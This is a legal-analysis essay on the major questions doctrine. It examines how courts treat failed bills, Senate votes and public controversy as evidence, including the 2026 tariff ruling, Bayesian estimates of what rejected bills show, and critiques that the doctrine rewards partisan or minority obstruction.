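In January 2019, Representative Sean Duffy introduced the United States Reciprocal Trade Act, which would have let the President raise the tariff on a product to match what the exporting country charged on American goods. Trump asked Congress to pass it in his State of the Union address the following month, but Congress did not. Following the approach of West Virginia v. EPA, Roberts could have written in Learning Resources that the President had used an old statute to claim a power that Congress had declined to give him in a new one. The bill resembled Trump's worldwide tariffs more closely than a carbon tax resembled the Clean Power Plan, since Trump called those tariffs "reciprocal" too.

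Even this bill would have been weak evidence of what the 1977 law meant, because it would have created a standing power that needed no emergency. That power was also narrower than the one Trump later claimed, because the foreign country's own tariff rate would have limited his. Congress's refusal to grant a limited power might suggest that in 2019 it would also have refused an unlimited one, but a different Congress passed the 1977 law.

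The Senate's votes in 2025 were more direct. Congress can end a declared emergency by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but a resolution against the worldwide tariffs failed on a 49 to 49 tie. In late October the Senate passed three resolutions: 52 to 48 on a separate set of tariffs against Brazil, 50 to 46 on Canada, and 51 to 47 on the worldwide tariffs. The last vote came six days before the justices heard the case. Four or five Republicans joined the Democrats on each resolution that passed. House leaders used procedural rules to prevent votes there during 2025.

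These votes closely resemble the Senate's vote against the workplace vaccine rule, which the Court in 2022 called the most noteworthy action by either chamber, and the margin on the Brazil tariffs was the same. In both years the Senate opposed a President's policy with some votes from his own party, the House had not acted by the end of the year, and the resolution did not interpret the statute. The tariff votes were, if anything, stronger evidence of Congress's mood, because the Senate voted again after its first attempt and reversed its earlier result on the worldwide tariffs.

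Roberts mentioned none of these votes in 2026, and neither did Gorsuch, who had relied on the vaccine vote in his concurrence in that case. They may have thought the votes unnecessary, given the sums involved and the constitutional status of taxation. That is a good reason to omit them, but it would have been just as good in 2022, when the vaccine rule covered 84 million people. The Court seems to treat a vote in one chamber as evidence it may use or ignore, so it is hard to say that the vaccine case established any rule about such votes.

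### Silence in the separate opinions

Kavanaugh's dissent discusses congressional inaction in two places, with opposite effects. He listed four considerations for deciding whether a broadly worded statute gives clear authorization: whether the power is new, how the executive has read the statute before, whether the action matches the official's expertise, and whether the wording is cryptic. On the first, he noted that the Court has been more skeptical when Congress "conspicuously and repeatedly declined to enact" a law authorizing the action. He did not ask whether Congress had declined to enact a tariff law, perhaps because he argued that the power had been familiar since before 1977.

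Public debate is not among the four considerations that Kavanaugh drew from the precedents and said Gorsuch and Barrett had drawn from them too. He cited *Gonzales v. Oregon* as an example of an official acting outside his field and relying on oblique language. Those were the main grounds of the 2006 decision, and he left out its sentence about the national debate. He mentioned the argument over tariffs only at the start of his dissent, where he wrote that tariffs had "generated vigorous policy debates" and that the courts should not resolve those debates. On this view, a heated debate is a reason for judges to read the statute neutrally and stay out of the dispute, which is closer to the original use of the phrase about national debate in *Washington v. Glucksberg*.

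Kavanaugh's second argument from congressional inaction favored the President. In 1981 the Court had let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the settlement that freed the Tehran hostages. The Court acknowledged that no statute specifically authorized the suspension, but it relied partly on Congress's long acquiescence in similar settlements. Kavanaugh argued that if Congress's silence was enough in that case, the words "regulate" and "importation" should be enough for tariffs. Roberts replied that the 1981 decision was deliberately narrow and had nothing to do with tariffs. Gorsuch added that the decision had rested partly on the President's independent power, and everyone agreed that he has no such power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

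The dissent's strongest historical argument concerned the origin of IEEPA's wording. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10% tariff on most imports. When importers sued, his administration defended it under an older law that contained the same words about regulating importation, and in 1975 a specialized appeals court agreed. In 1977 Congress copied those words into IEEPA, and a House committee report mentioned both the tariff and the ruling. Kavanaugh concluded that anyone paying attention at the time would have understood the words to include tariffs.

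O'Connor reasoned the same way in the tobacco case. The 1975 ruling is better evidence than any failed bill because it concerns the Congress that chose the words. The majority answered that one ruling by an intermediate court had not settled the phrase's meaning. Roberts also quoted the same committee report's complaint that Presidents had turned the older law into something quite different from what Congress had envisioned. That complaint weakens Kavanaugh's inference but does not defeat it, since Congress could dislike how Presidents had used a power and still keep it for emergencies. Jackson, writing alone, would have relied directly on the committee reports, which described the provision as a power to control or freeze foreign property. She saw no reason to guess what Congress wanted when its committees had explained it.

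Gorsuch gave another reason why Congress's silence is hard to interpret. A private employer who disagrees with an agent can withdraw the agent's authority, but Congress cannot easily do the same, because a President who has gained a power will probably veto a bill to take it back. A majority of each chamber might therefore oppose a policy and still fail to stop it. Kavanaugh replied that either chamber can refuse to approve the spending on which a policy depends, and that the Senate can hold up the President's nominees. Both are partly right. A chamber willing to risk a budget fight can put real pressure on a President, but its failure to start that fight is weak evidence that it approves of what he did. Dreeben notes that the majority neither accepted nor rejected the point about vetoes, and suggests that courts should first find out how often Congress has recovered powers in the past.

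### The doctrine in 2026

The six justices in the 6–3 *Learning Resources* majority split over the major questions doctrine, and only three applied it. Gorsuch claimed that Kagan had all but adopted the doctrine, and she replied that she was not a convert. Kavanaugh doubted that Roberts's analysis would bind lower courts in later foreign affairs cases, because only three justices had endorsed it in that context.

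The Regulatory Review's essay concludes that the major questions doctrine looks "more tenuous", though the Court is unlikely to abandon it openly soon. Levin sees nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that Roberts would have decided the tariff case differently without the doctrine. Levin also thinks Barrett now supports it only in name, because she describes it as ordinary interpretation and says the Court has not adopted a stronger version, at least not yet.

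Levin is probably right about Barrett, but the votes look different in a domestic case. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of the doctrine and described it as a thumb on the scale against the executive. Thomas and Alito joined his opinion in full, and Thomas's own dissent disputed only whether the doctrine's constitutional concerns reach import duties. With Roberts and Gorsuch, that makes five justices who could still demand clear authorization from an agency that regulates power plants or workplaces. Dreeben doubts that Kagan will become less receptive to agencies in more routine disputes, so the old division could easily return.

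The Court decided the tariff case, its largest under the major questions doctrine by the sums at stake, without relying on political controversy. But no justice rejected controversy as a sign that a question is major, and the 2022 and 2023 rulings that relied on it remain precedents. Rejected bills have a firmer place in the doctrine than public debate does, since Kavanaugh still counted them among the reasons for skepticism. A future majority could cite them against an agency, as Roberts did in the power plant case.

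## What a rejected bill can and cannot show

A judge who cites a rejected bill against an agency seldom writes out the whole argument. It has four steps:

1. The bill would have granted the power that the agency now claims.
2. Congress rejected the bill.
3. So Congress did not want the agency to have the power.
4. So an older law, already in force, does not grant it.

Inferring intent from inaction often works between two people. Eskridge (1988), in *Interpreting Legislative Inaction*, imagines a woman who keeps sending a helper out for "soupmeat". The helper brings beef every week for a year, and she never objects. When her spouse suggests chicken instead, she again asks only for soupmeat. The helper can reasonably conclude that she means beef. Eskridge argues that Congress differs from this woman because its membership changes every two years, it consists of hundreds of people in two chambers,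 and its procedures make inaction far more likely than action.

### Whether the bill matches the power

A rejected bill can resemble the disputed power but concern something else. In 1871, while writing a civil rights law, Congress rejected an amendment that would have made local governments pay for damage done by rioters. The Supreme Court relied on that rejection in 1961 when it held that people could not sue cities under the law. It reversed itself in 1978, concluding that the legislators had objected to making cities answer for the acts of private citizens, so the rejection was not evidence about suits over a city's own conduct. The same Congress had rejected the amendment and written the law, which made the evidence about as strong as this kind can be, yet the Court misread it for 17 years. The carbon taxes that Roberts counted against the Clean Power Plan matched the disputed power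 less closely than the 1871 amendment did.

### How bills fail

Most bills die without a vote. A committee chair can decline to take one up, party leaders can keep it off the floor, and a minority of senators can block it with a filibuster. Eskridge gives the example of a 1984 case in which the Court held that a federal ban on sex discrimination in education applied only to the programs that received federal money, not to the whole institution. Hardly anyone in Congress defended the ruling. The House passed a bill to overturn it, but a filibuster stopped the bill in the Senate. In the next Congress, two House committees approved a bill that never reached the floor. Another bill had 51 Senate sponsors in 1987 and still took a year to pass. The President vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto in 1988. A judge who consulted the record in 1986 would have found several rejected bills and might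 have wrongly concluded that Congress agreed with the Court.

In his 1987 dissent in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency*, Justice Scalia called it "a canard" that congressional inaction vindicates a court's ruling. The majority had defended an earlier ruling, which let employers adopt affirmative action voluntarily, partly by noting that Congress had never amended the law to reject it. Scalia replied that Congress may leave a ruling alone because its members cannot agree on a replacement, do not know about the ruling, do not care, or are afraid of the issue.

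A floor vote removes only some of these doubts. In 1972 Senator Roman Hruska proposed to make two newer statutes the only remedies for job discrimination, which would have cut off such suits under a civil rights law of 1866. The Court later cited the amendment's defeat as a clear sign that Congress agreed with the Court that the 1866 law covers private discrimination. Eskridge found that the amendment had failed on a tie of 33 to 33, and that a 34th senator who favored it was on the floor but had agreed to withhold his vote to balance an absent colleague's. A motion to reconsider then lost more clearly, by 50 to 37. In any case, Hruska objected to employers facing several lawsuits over one offense, and he had expressed no opinion on whether the 1866 law covered private employers.

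### Members who think the power already exists

In 1990 the Supreme Court considered a rejected bill of almost exactly the kind the argument needs, and refused to draw the inference. The case concerned the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency that insures private pensions. The agency had become responsible for the underfunded pension plans of LTV, a steelmaker. When LTV set up new plans that gave its workers much the same benefits, the agency ordered the company to take the old plans back. In 1987 Congress had considered but not enacted a provision expressly authorizing the agency to prohibit such new plans, and an appeals court counted this against the agency.

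In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.*, the Supreme Court called a proposal that does not become law "particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. The Court wrote that such a failure supports several equally plausible inferences, including that the existing law "already incorporated the offered change." Congress knew how the agency was treating LTV when it dropped the proposed provision. It may have done so because it believed the agency was using its authority properly, which the Court thought at least as plausible as any other explanation.

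This is a serious problem for the third step. A member who opposes a bill because it is dangerous and a member who opposes it because it is unnecessary leave the same record, but they hold opposite views of the older law. A judge can sometimes tell them apart from speeches or committee reports, but not from the bill's number and failure alone.

### A later Congress and an older law

In *Solid Waste Agency of Northern Cook County v. United States Army Corps* (2001), the government tried to use a failed bill in its own favor. The Army Corps of Engineers claimed authority over ponds in an abandoned Illinois gravel pit because migratory birds used them. It relied on a 1972 law about "navigable waters" and pointed out that a 1977 bill to narrow that term had failed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that members may propose a bill for any number of reasons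 and reject it for "just as many others". He also called the connection between the Congress of 1977 and the intent of the Congress of 1972 "considerably attenuated".

The gap in that case was five years, much shorter than in the power plant case. Rehnquist's majority was the same five justices who had decided the tobacco case ten months earlier. They had said then that they were not relying on Congress's failure to act, so the two rulings are compatible, but only if one takes that disclaimer seriously.

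Eskridge also raises a formal objection to relying on Congress's later silence about a statute. Courts have long held that what later members of Congress say about an old statute is not authoritative, because Congress's job ends when it passes the law. It is hard to see why their silence should count for more than their statements.

### A numerical example

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how far a failed bill should move a judge. The judge starts with the odds that the older law grants the power, and multiplies them by a ratio that measures the new evidence:

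new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the power exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

Congress completed 275 of the 19,315 measures introduced in 2023–2024, or about 1.4%, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. That Congress produced the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The next Congress has also been slow, enacting 101 laws in its first 534 days, by the count of the website Legis1. The true success rate is somewhat higher because the total seems to include resolutions that could never become law, and because leaders often fold one bill into another.

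Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the older law grants the power. To give the bill's failure as much weight as possible, suppose also that the bill was certain to fail if the power did not exist, and 98.6% likely to fail if it did, given the ordinary 1.4% chance of passing. The failure then lowers the judge's estimate that the power exists from 50% to 49.6%. If the ordinary chance of passing were 5%, the estimate would fall to 48.7%. The failure could also raise the estimate, because legislators have little reason to pass a bill that duplicates existing law, so the bill may be slightly more likely to fail if the power exists.

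A bill's introduction can matter more than its failure. Members are presumably more likely to propose a grant of power when they think it is missing. If they are twice as likely to do so, the judge's estimate of the chance that the power already exists falls from 50% to 33.3% when the bill is introduced, and the bill's later failure lowers it no further than 33.0%. The factor of two is invented, and it is probably too high for many bills, because members also introduce bills to clarify the law or to get attention. But the comparison does not depend much on the exact number. Almost all the evidence that an ordinary rejected bill provides is available before it fails.

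A bill's failure is stronger evidence about whether an agency already has a power when the bill had a real chance of passing. Suppose a bill reaches the floor with a 60% chance of passing if the power exists and a 20% chance if it does not, perhaps because members who are content with the existing power would vote to confirm it. If a judge initially thought there was a 50% chance that the power exists, the bill's defeat would lower that estimate to 33%. A court that wants to use a failed bill as evidence should therefore ask how close it came to passing.

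Repeated failures are not independent evidence, because sponsors reintroduce the same bill and the same committee or filibuster can stop all of them. In a 1972 case on baseball's exemption from antitrust law, the Court relied on more than fifty bills from 1957 to 1965, none of which became law. If these failures had been independent, fifty of them at the 1.4% rate would have lowered an estimate of 50% to about 33%. Eskridge also shows that the baseball bills support several readings. Most would have widened the exemption, and one chamber twice passed such a bill. Members of the other chamber may have liked the exemption as it was, or disliked it and refused to extend it.

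Farber (1988), in the same symposium, used probability to defend treating Congress's silence as evidence that it approves of a court's interpretation. In his argument, as Eskridge reports it, an urn of white marbles stands for a Congress that approves, and an urn with equal numbers of white and black marbles stands for a Congress with other attitudes. Drawing a white marble means that Congress leaves the interpretation alone, and a white marble is more likely to have come from the first urn. Eskridge criticized this argument and proposed three urns: 4 white marbles for approval, 2 white and 2 black for disapproval, and 44 white and 6 black for apathy or ignorance. Only 4 of the 50 white marbles are in the approval urn, so if Congress leaves the interpretation alone, the chance that it approves is 8%.

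Eskridge's numbers do not quite refute Farber. Before the draw, 4 of the 58 marbles (6.9%) belonged to the urn for approval, so Farber was right that the white marble raised the chance of approval. But Eskridge was right that the increase was small, about one percentage point, and the size of the change matters more to a court than its direction.

### Cases that relied on failed bills

Despite its warnings, the Court has often given weight to failed bills. In 1970 the Internal Revenue Service began denying tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. When the Court upheld this policy in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), it noted that Congress had held hearings on the subject and that at least 13 bills to overturn the policy had failed. It concluded that Congress had acquiesced. In 2001 Rehnquist described this as an exceptional case of "overwhelming evidence".

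A law that Congress enacted in 1976 was a stronger part of that evidence than the bills. It denied tax exemptions to social clubs that discriminated by race, and the committee reports endorsed the policy on schools. Eskridge's look at the earlier history shows that the argument would have been much weaker without that law. Before 1970 the tax agency had taken the opposite position, Congress had left that alone too, and a 1965 bill to change it had failed. A judge who used the same method in 1969 would have concluded that Congress wanted schools that discriminated by race to keep their exemptions.

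In a 1940 tax case, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that judges "walk on quicksand" when they look for a legal rule in Congress's failure to correct them. But he relied on a rejected proposal in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion, Frankfurter pointed to the debates over the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which dealt with labor disputes. The House had voted down, by a wide margin, an amendment to let the President seize plants in an emergency, and Congress had given him other, milder tools. Frankfurter thought Congress had withheld the power as plainly as if it had written a prohibition.

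One can accept both opinions. In 1947 Congress debated and voted on the power that Truman later used, and enacted a different solution in the same law. Truman also relied on the Constitution to justify the seizure, not on an older statute, so Frankfurter did not need to take the fourth step and infer the meaning of an old law from a later bill's failure.

Eskridge considers this kind of rejection the most persuasive, because the people who turned the proposal down were writing the law. His example also comes from the 1947 Act. House and Senate negotiators had dropped a provision that would have let federal courts issue injunctions in suits over labor contracts. In 1962 the Court cited their choice when it refused an employer an injunction against a strike that broke such a contract. Eight years later it overruled that decision without mentioning the negotiators' choice.

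### An agency that asks and is refused

A year after the quicksand opinion, Frankfurter wrote for the Court in a case about candy. Bunte Brothers, an Illinois manufacturer, sold "break and take" packages, in which chance determined how much candy the customer got. The Federal Trade Commission considered this an unfair method of competition and had forbidden about 120 other companies to sell such candy across state lines. Bunte sold it within Illinois, where it had an advantage over competitors from other states. The commission ordered Bunte to stop, under a statute that prohibited unfair methods of competition "in commerce", which meant interstate commerce.

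In *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court that the commission had no authority over sales within Illinois, because they were not "in" interstate commerce even if they affected it. He added that the commission had not claimed this power for a quarter of a century, and that in 1935 it had asked Congress, without success, for express authority over transactions "affecting" commerce. In language that would fit easily into an opinion from 2022, he wrote that a federal inroad on local business of "such far-reaching import" should await a clearer mandate from Congress.

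The commission's request is better evidence than a bill from an individual member. An agency knows its own statute and usually has an interest in reading its powers broadly, so a request suggests that its lawyers had doubts. If an agency is five times as likely to ask for a power it lacks as for one it has, the request lowers a 50% estimate that it has the power to 16.7%. If the request then has only the ordinary chance of success, its failure lowers the estimate to 16.5%, so nearly all of the change again comes from the request.

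Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the request showed only "that doubts existed" and did not help resolve them. An agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, to avoid years of litigation. That is a fair reason to make the factor smaller than five, but doubts within the agency are still some evidence when the statute is a close call. A practical objection seems stronger. If courts count a request against the agency that makes it, agencies will learn not to ask, even though the doctrine is supposed to send large questions to Congress.

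The Court used a similar request in a 1975 securities case. For two decades courts had allowed only people who had actually bought or sold shares to sue for fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress in 1957 and 1959 to let more people sue, and a Senate committee held hearings, but Congress did not pass the proposals. The Court cited this history when it kept the rule. The history helped show that Congress had known about the rule and left it in place. The request was hardly needed as proof of what the law was, because courts and commentators had treated the rule as settled.

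Eskridge builds a broader defense of the Court's practice on cases like this. He argues that the decisions make little sense as findings about what Congress intended, but more sense as applications of a presumption in favor of settled interpretations on which people have come to rely. On this view, failed bills show only that nobody changed the settled interpretation. This fits the tobacco case, where the FDA had disclaimed authority for most of a century. It fits the power plant case less well, because before 2015 the EPA had never based a limit on generation shifting, but no court or agency had settled that it could not.

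### Evidence of importance

The best defense of using rejected bills in the major questions doctrine treats them as evidence that a question is important and contested, as Gorsuch's footnote in the power plant case does, and relies on other evidence for what the old law means. This defense doesn't depend on the four steps. It also avoids most of the objections above, because it no longer matters why the bill failed, whether members thought it redundant, or which Congress considered it.

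Hearings and floor debates are better evidence of a question's importance than the mere introduction of a bill. Eskridge notes that Congress has time for few subjects, and that a proposal gets some of that time only if leaders consider it urgent. By this measure, the House's narrow vote for cap-and-trade in 2009 is much stronger evidence of importance than any of the carbon tax bills.

If courts used bills only to show that a subject is important, a bill's outcome would make no difference. A bill that passed would show this at least as well as one that failed, and a judge would need to write only that Congress had "considered" a policy. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* the outcome mattered. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision describes a program that Congress "had conspicuously declined to enact itself", and gives this as a reason to hesitate before concluding that Congress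 meant to confer the authority. This treats the failure as evidence of what Congress meant. Frankfurter openly did the same in 1941, when he cited the commission's failed request to decide whether Congress had granted the power. In the tariff case Kavanaugh listed Congress's refusal to pass a law among the considerations for deciding whether authorization is clear, a question that arises only after a judge has found the case to be major. The student debt opinion, with its count of 80 bills, separated the two uses better than the others.

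Even if a judge always treated rejected bills as evidence only of a question's importance, and not of the statute's meaning, the bills might still decide the outcome by triggering the clear-statement rule. Deacon and Litman argue that political controversy can in this way effectively amend a statute without any vote to amend it. The bills can change the outcome only when other evidence leaves the question's importance in doubt, and a bill that never reached a vote is weak evidence for resolving that doubt.

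### Congressional events by strength of evidence

The table ranks Congress's actions and failures to act by how much they reveal about the meaning of an older law. The order is approximate, and a well-documented event can be stronger evidence than a poorly documented one ranked above it.

| Event | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts a law that decides the question | Removal of tobacco from the consumer product agency's powers (1976) | Conclusive on what the law decides, because courts must apply it |
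| Congress enacts a law that takes a known interpretation for granted | Tax law on discriminating social clubs (1976) | Strong, if members knew of the interpretation |
| The Congress that is writing a law votes down the power | Amendment on seizing plants (1947) | Strong, if the proposal matches the disputed power |
| An agency asks for the power and does not get it | Federal Trade Commission (1935) | Moderate, almost all of it from the request |
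| A later Congress votes down a bill on the floor | Hruska amendment (1972) | Weak to moderate, depending on the margin and the stated reasons |
| One chamber passes a measure and the other does not act | Cap-and-trade bill (2009), resolution against the vaccine rule (2021) | Weak, and open to opposite readings |
| A temporary law expires | Eviction ban (2020) | Weak, since the expiry takes no decision |
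| A bill dies without a vote | Carbon tax bill (2011) | Close to none |
| Nobody introduces a bill | Silence after the affirmative action ruling | None without other evidence |

Bills would rank differently as evidence of a question's importance than as evidence of what a statute means. A bill that passes one chamber after a long fight shows that legislators care about its subject, though it reveals little about the older law. A technical amendment that both chambers approve without debate can settle what a statute means but shows almost nothing about whether the public cares.

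## Whether the controversy test rewards partisan conflict

Public debate and failed bills have counted against the executive in some of the Supreme Court's cases and gone unmentioned in others.

| Case | Public debate in the main opinion | What Congress later did or declined to do | Kind of controversy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco (2000) | 700,000 comments, only in the facts | Enacted tobacco laws; bills that failed | Wide public attention | FDA lost, 5–4 |
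| Assisted suicide (2006) | "Earnest and profound debate" | Failed bills, only in the facts | Moral disagreement, mostly in the states | Attorney General lost, 6–3 |
| Evictions (2021) | None | A ban that Congress let expire | None cited | CDC lost, 6–3 |
| Vaccines at work (2022) | None | A Senate vote against the rule | Division between the parties | OSHA lost, 6–3 |
| Vaccines in health care (2022) | None | None cited | The same division, which the majority did not discuss | Health secretary won, 5–4 |
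| Power plants (2022) | The phrase from 2006 | Four failed bills | Division between the parties | EPA lost, 6–3 |
| Student debt (2023) | The phrase from 2006 and a newspaper report | A count of more than 80 bills | Division between the parties | Education secretary lost, 6–3 |
| Tariffs (2026) | None | None cited, though the Senate had voted to end the emergencies | Division between and within the parties, which Roberts did not discuss | President lost, 6–3 |

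The executive lost four of these cases (tobacco, evictions, vaccines at work and tariffs) even though the main opinion in each did not rely on public debate. It won another despite a bitter national argument over vaccines. But three opinions did count public debate as a reason against the executive, and Deacon and Litman argue that using controversy this way does real damage. Some of their charges are much better supported than others.

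### Narrowing a statute without amending it

If controversy helps to trigger the major questions doctrine, an agency that would have won on the ordinary meaning of a statute will sometimes lose because people argued about its policy. The policy's opponents will have narrowed the statute without persuading Congress to amend it. Deacon and Litman compare this to delegating power from the Congress that wrote the law to later political parties.

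Deacon and Litman's main example is the workplace vaccine rule. Donald Trump had likened the virus to the flu, conservative commentators suggested that vaccination made infection more likely, and some Republican-controlled states banned vaccine mandates. A county's vaccination rate became a good guide to how it voted. Deacon and Litman argue that judges saw the rule as major partly because of this campaign. They write that courts in earlier cases mostly looked at costs. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, for instance, the lead opinion cited about $266 million in capital investment. Opponents can make a rule more controversial more easily than they can change what it costs.

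At her confirmation hearing, Barrett described a "super-precedent" as a ruling that nobody is seriously pushing to overrule. That definition gives people who dislike a ruling a reason never to accept it. Deacon and Litman see much the same incentive in the controversy test. General authority may be enough for an agency's policy unless opponents keep fighting it, in which case the agency may need explicit authority.

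In the abstract of a 2022 draft, Deacon and Litman wrote that the doctrine provides "additional mechanisms for polarization". The published article makes the more careful claim that opponents can have this effect "whether as part of a conscious strategy or not". The careful version is better because people who oppose a policy already have a strong reason to stir up anger about it, which is to win elections, and much of the campaign against the vaccines came before the Court had decided any of its pandemic cases. The doctrine probably adds little to that motive, but an agency could still lose a close case because of the anger, even if nobody planned it.

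Deacon and Litman accept that no single sign of majorness seems to be enough, and lower courts have not always been persuaded when challengers relied on controversy. In *Elephants in Mouseholes*, Ritter (2024) examined complaints and decisions from the year after the power plant case and found that challengers often called a policy controversial without offering any measure of controversy, and that some suggested anything an agency did about climate change or guns would be major. Utah and other plaintiffs made the climate argument against a Labor Department rule that let retirement plan managers consider climate risks. According to Brunstein (2023), in *Major Questions in Lower Courts*, Judge Kacsmaryk, a Republican appointee, held that the doctrine did not apply.

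Defenders of the doctrine reply that contested choices belong to elected legislators. Capozzi (2025), like Gorsuch, argues that the doctrine enforces the Constitution's rules for lawmaking. But those rules are the same for popular and unpopular policies, so an agency's powers don't depend on public approval. The reply therefore supports requiring clear authority for large policies whether or not anyone objects to them. Disagreement is what makes bargaining in Congress over new laws valuable, but that leaves open whether Congress already settled the matter in an existing law.

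### Chadha and Clinton v. City of New York

In two decisions, the Supreme Court held that federal law can change only through the full legislative process. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration judge had suspended a man's deportation, and the House overrode that decision by resolution under a statute that let either chamber do so. The Court struck down that part of the statute because Congress must legislate through a "single, finely wrought and exhaustively considered, procedure", in which both chambers pass a measure and present it to the President. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Court struck down a law that let the President cancel spending items after signing them, because the President had in effect amended two Acts of Congress on his own.

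Deacon and Litman write that the major questions doctrine "sits uneasily" with these precedents. If neither the House nor the President can change the law alone, it seems odd that public controversy can. The workplace vaccine case comes closest to *Chadha*, because the majority counted the Senate's vote against the rule as a point against the agency, even though the House had not voted against the rule and the Senate's vote had no legal force.

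The best reply is that controversy has no legal effect of its own. In *Chadha*, the House's resolution canceled Chadha's right to stay in the country, and no judge had to agree. Under the major questions doctrine, a judge weighs controversy with other evidence to decide what an existing statute means, which is ordinary judicial work. Courts also apply presumptions that Congress never enacted, such as the presumption that a new law does not penalize past conduct, and few people would say these amend statutes. The doctrine therefore does not violate the rule in *Chadha*. Deacon and Litman do not quite claim that it does, and they concede that the Court's reasoning in *Clinton* is debatable.

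Drafters can write with a presumption about past conduct in mind, because it will be the same in fifty years. A presumption about controversy, however, depends on later politics, and nobody drafting a workplace safety law in 1970 could have known that vaccination would divide the parties in 2021. This is a particular problem for textualists, most of whom believe that a statute keeps the meaning it had when Congress enacted it. The objection is sound and does not depend on either precedent.

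### What a minority can do with a blocked bill

According to Deacon and Litman, courts that rely on failed bills let a Senate minority narrow existing laws as well as block new ones. Suppose a statute probably allows an agency to act, but the text leaves some doubt. Supporters introduce a bill to remove the doubt, and 41 senators block it with a filibuster. Ordinarily, the bill's failure would not change the agency's authority. But if a court counts the failure against the agency, those senators have weakened a law that an earlier Congress passed, and later administrations will also have less power, however popular they are. A party that controls only the House can do the same by refusing to pass the bill.

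Some other signs of controversy have the same defect. Gorsuch treats debates in state legislatures as a sign of controversy, but he does not say how many states must object, or whether they must contain most of the country's people. The polls on vaccine mandates raise a similar question, since a majority of Americans supported the mandates and the controversy consisted of a minority's opposition.

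Deacon and Litman add an argument about interest groups. Political economists have long thought that a small, organized industry will usually defeat a large, scattered public, because each member of the public has little at stake. The Clean Air Act was a rare victory for the scattered public. If industries can generate controversy after such a defeat and have a court read the law more narrowly, they get a second chance at the kind of politics that favors them.

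Ridgell (2024) counts the charge of minority rule among the most strident criticisms of the doctrine. Boykin (2024) defends the filibuster's role, arguing that important decisions made through legislation are accountable in a way that agency decisions are not. This is a reasonable defense of making new laws hard to pass, but it doesn't explain why a blocked bill should count against an old law, which also had to pass the Senate.

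Another reply is that Congress can still grant agencies the power they lack. The Federalist Society's *A Critique of the 'Congressional Dysfunction' Critique of the Major Questions Doctrine* answers Deacon and Litman with a list of major laws from the first two years of the Biden administration, including an infrastructure act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act. It argues that "dysfunction" is largely a matter of opinion, and that a passing political condition is a poor reason to reject a doctrine based on the Constitution.

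The list shows that Congress is not paralyzed, but it is weaker evidence that Congress can pass the kind of law the doctrine calls for. The Federalist Society essay describes the laws as bipartisan, but Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster, as the Cato Institute notes in a 2023 article. Senate rules largely confine that procedure to taxes and spending, so Congress can seldom use it to give an agency new regulatory authority.

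Critics also say that the doctrine favors Republicans. Postell (2024), in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, summarizes their argument that Republicans have structural advantages in Congress, so Democrats rely more on agencies and lose more when courts restrict them. That may describe 2021 to 2024, but either party can cite a blocked bill against the other's policies. In 2019 the Democratic House did not pass the tariff bill that Trump wanted, and under the reasoning of the power plant case, this would have counted against his tariffs.

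In *The Anti-Democratic Major Questions Doctrine*, Freeman and Stephenson (2023) argue more broadly that the doctrine weakens democratic accountability. In their view, it shifts power from the elected branches to the courts, makes policymaking less transparent, and worsens an already excessive tendency toward minority obstruction in Congress. Transparency might suffer because the government's own estimates counted against it in the tariff case, which gives officials a reason to play down their plans.

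The argument about accountability depends partly on which mistakes are easier to correct. If a court wrongly denies an agency a power, Congress must pass a law to restore it, and a minority of senators can block that law. If a court wrongly grants the power, Congress must pass a law to remove it, and the President can veto that law. Both laws are hard to pass, but voters can elect a President who will stop using a power, as happened with the Clean Power Plan, whereas no President can use a power that the Court has denied. Freeman and Stephenson seem to be right on this point, though Gorsuch would answer that policies which change with every election are themselves a problem.

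These replies do not refute the objection that counting failed bills allows minority rule. But the objection matters less in practice than the rhetoric suggests, because the Court has relied on failed bills in only a few cases and never on them alone.

### Whether judges notice only one side's objections

Judges have no agreed way to measure how controversial a policy is. Deacon and Litman suspect that judges therefore rely on their own sense of what is objectionable, and that this sense usually matches the views of the party that appointed them. They do not accuse judges of doing this on purpose.

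They cite polls in which more than half of Democrats supported the eviction ban, compared with 16% of Republican voters. Only 35% of Republicans supported a vaccine requirement for large companies. In another poll, 11% of Republicans called student debt relief a good idea. They report a similar gap between the parties over the Clean Power Plan. Republican appointees made up the majority that ruled against each policy.

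At the hearings on student debt, Roberts suggested that the program's fairness might bear on whether it was major. Kavanaugh spoke of "big winners and big losers", and Alito asked the government's lawyer why the policy was fair. Republican politicians had also complained that the program was unfair. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, had said that debt relief would take money from truck drivers and construction workers. The justices' remarks resembled these complaints, but fairness to people who never borrowed is an obvious concern, and Democrats could raise it too.

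The polls are weak evidence because all these policies came from Democratic administrations, though the eviction ban renewed an earlier one. Republican appointees tend to read agencies' powers narrowly, so they might have voted the same way without any mention of controversy. A controversial policy from a Republican administration would be a better test, and the tariff case is the largest example so far.

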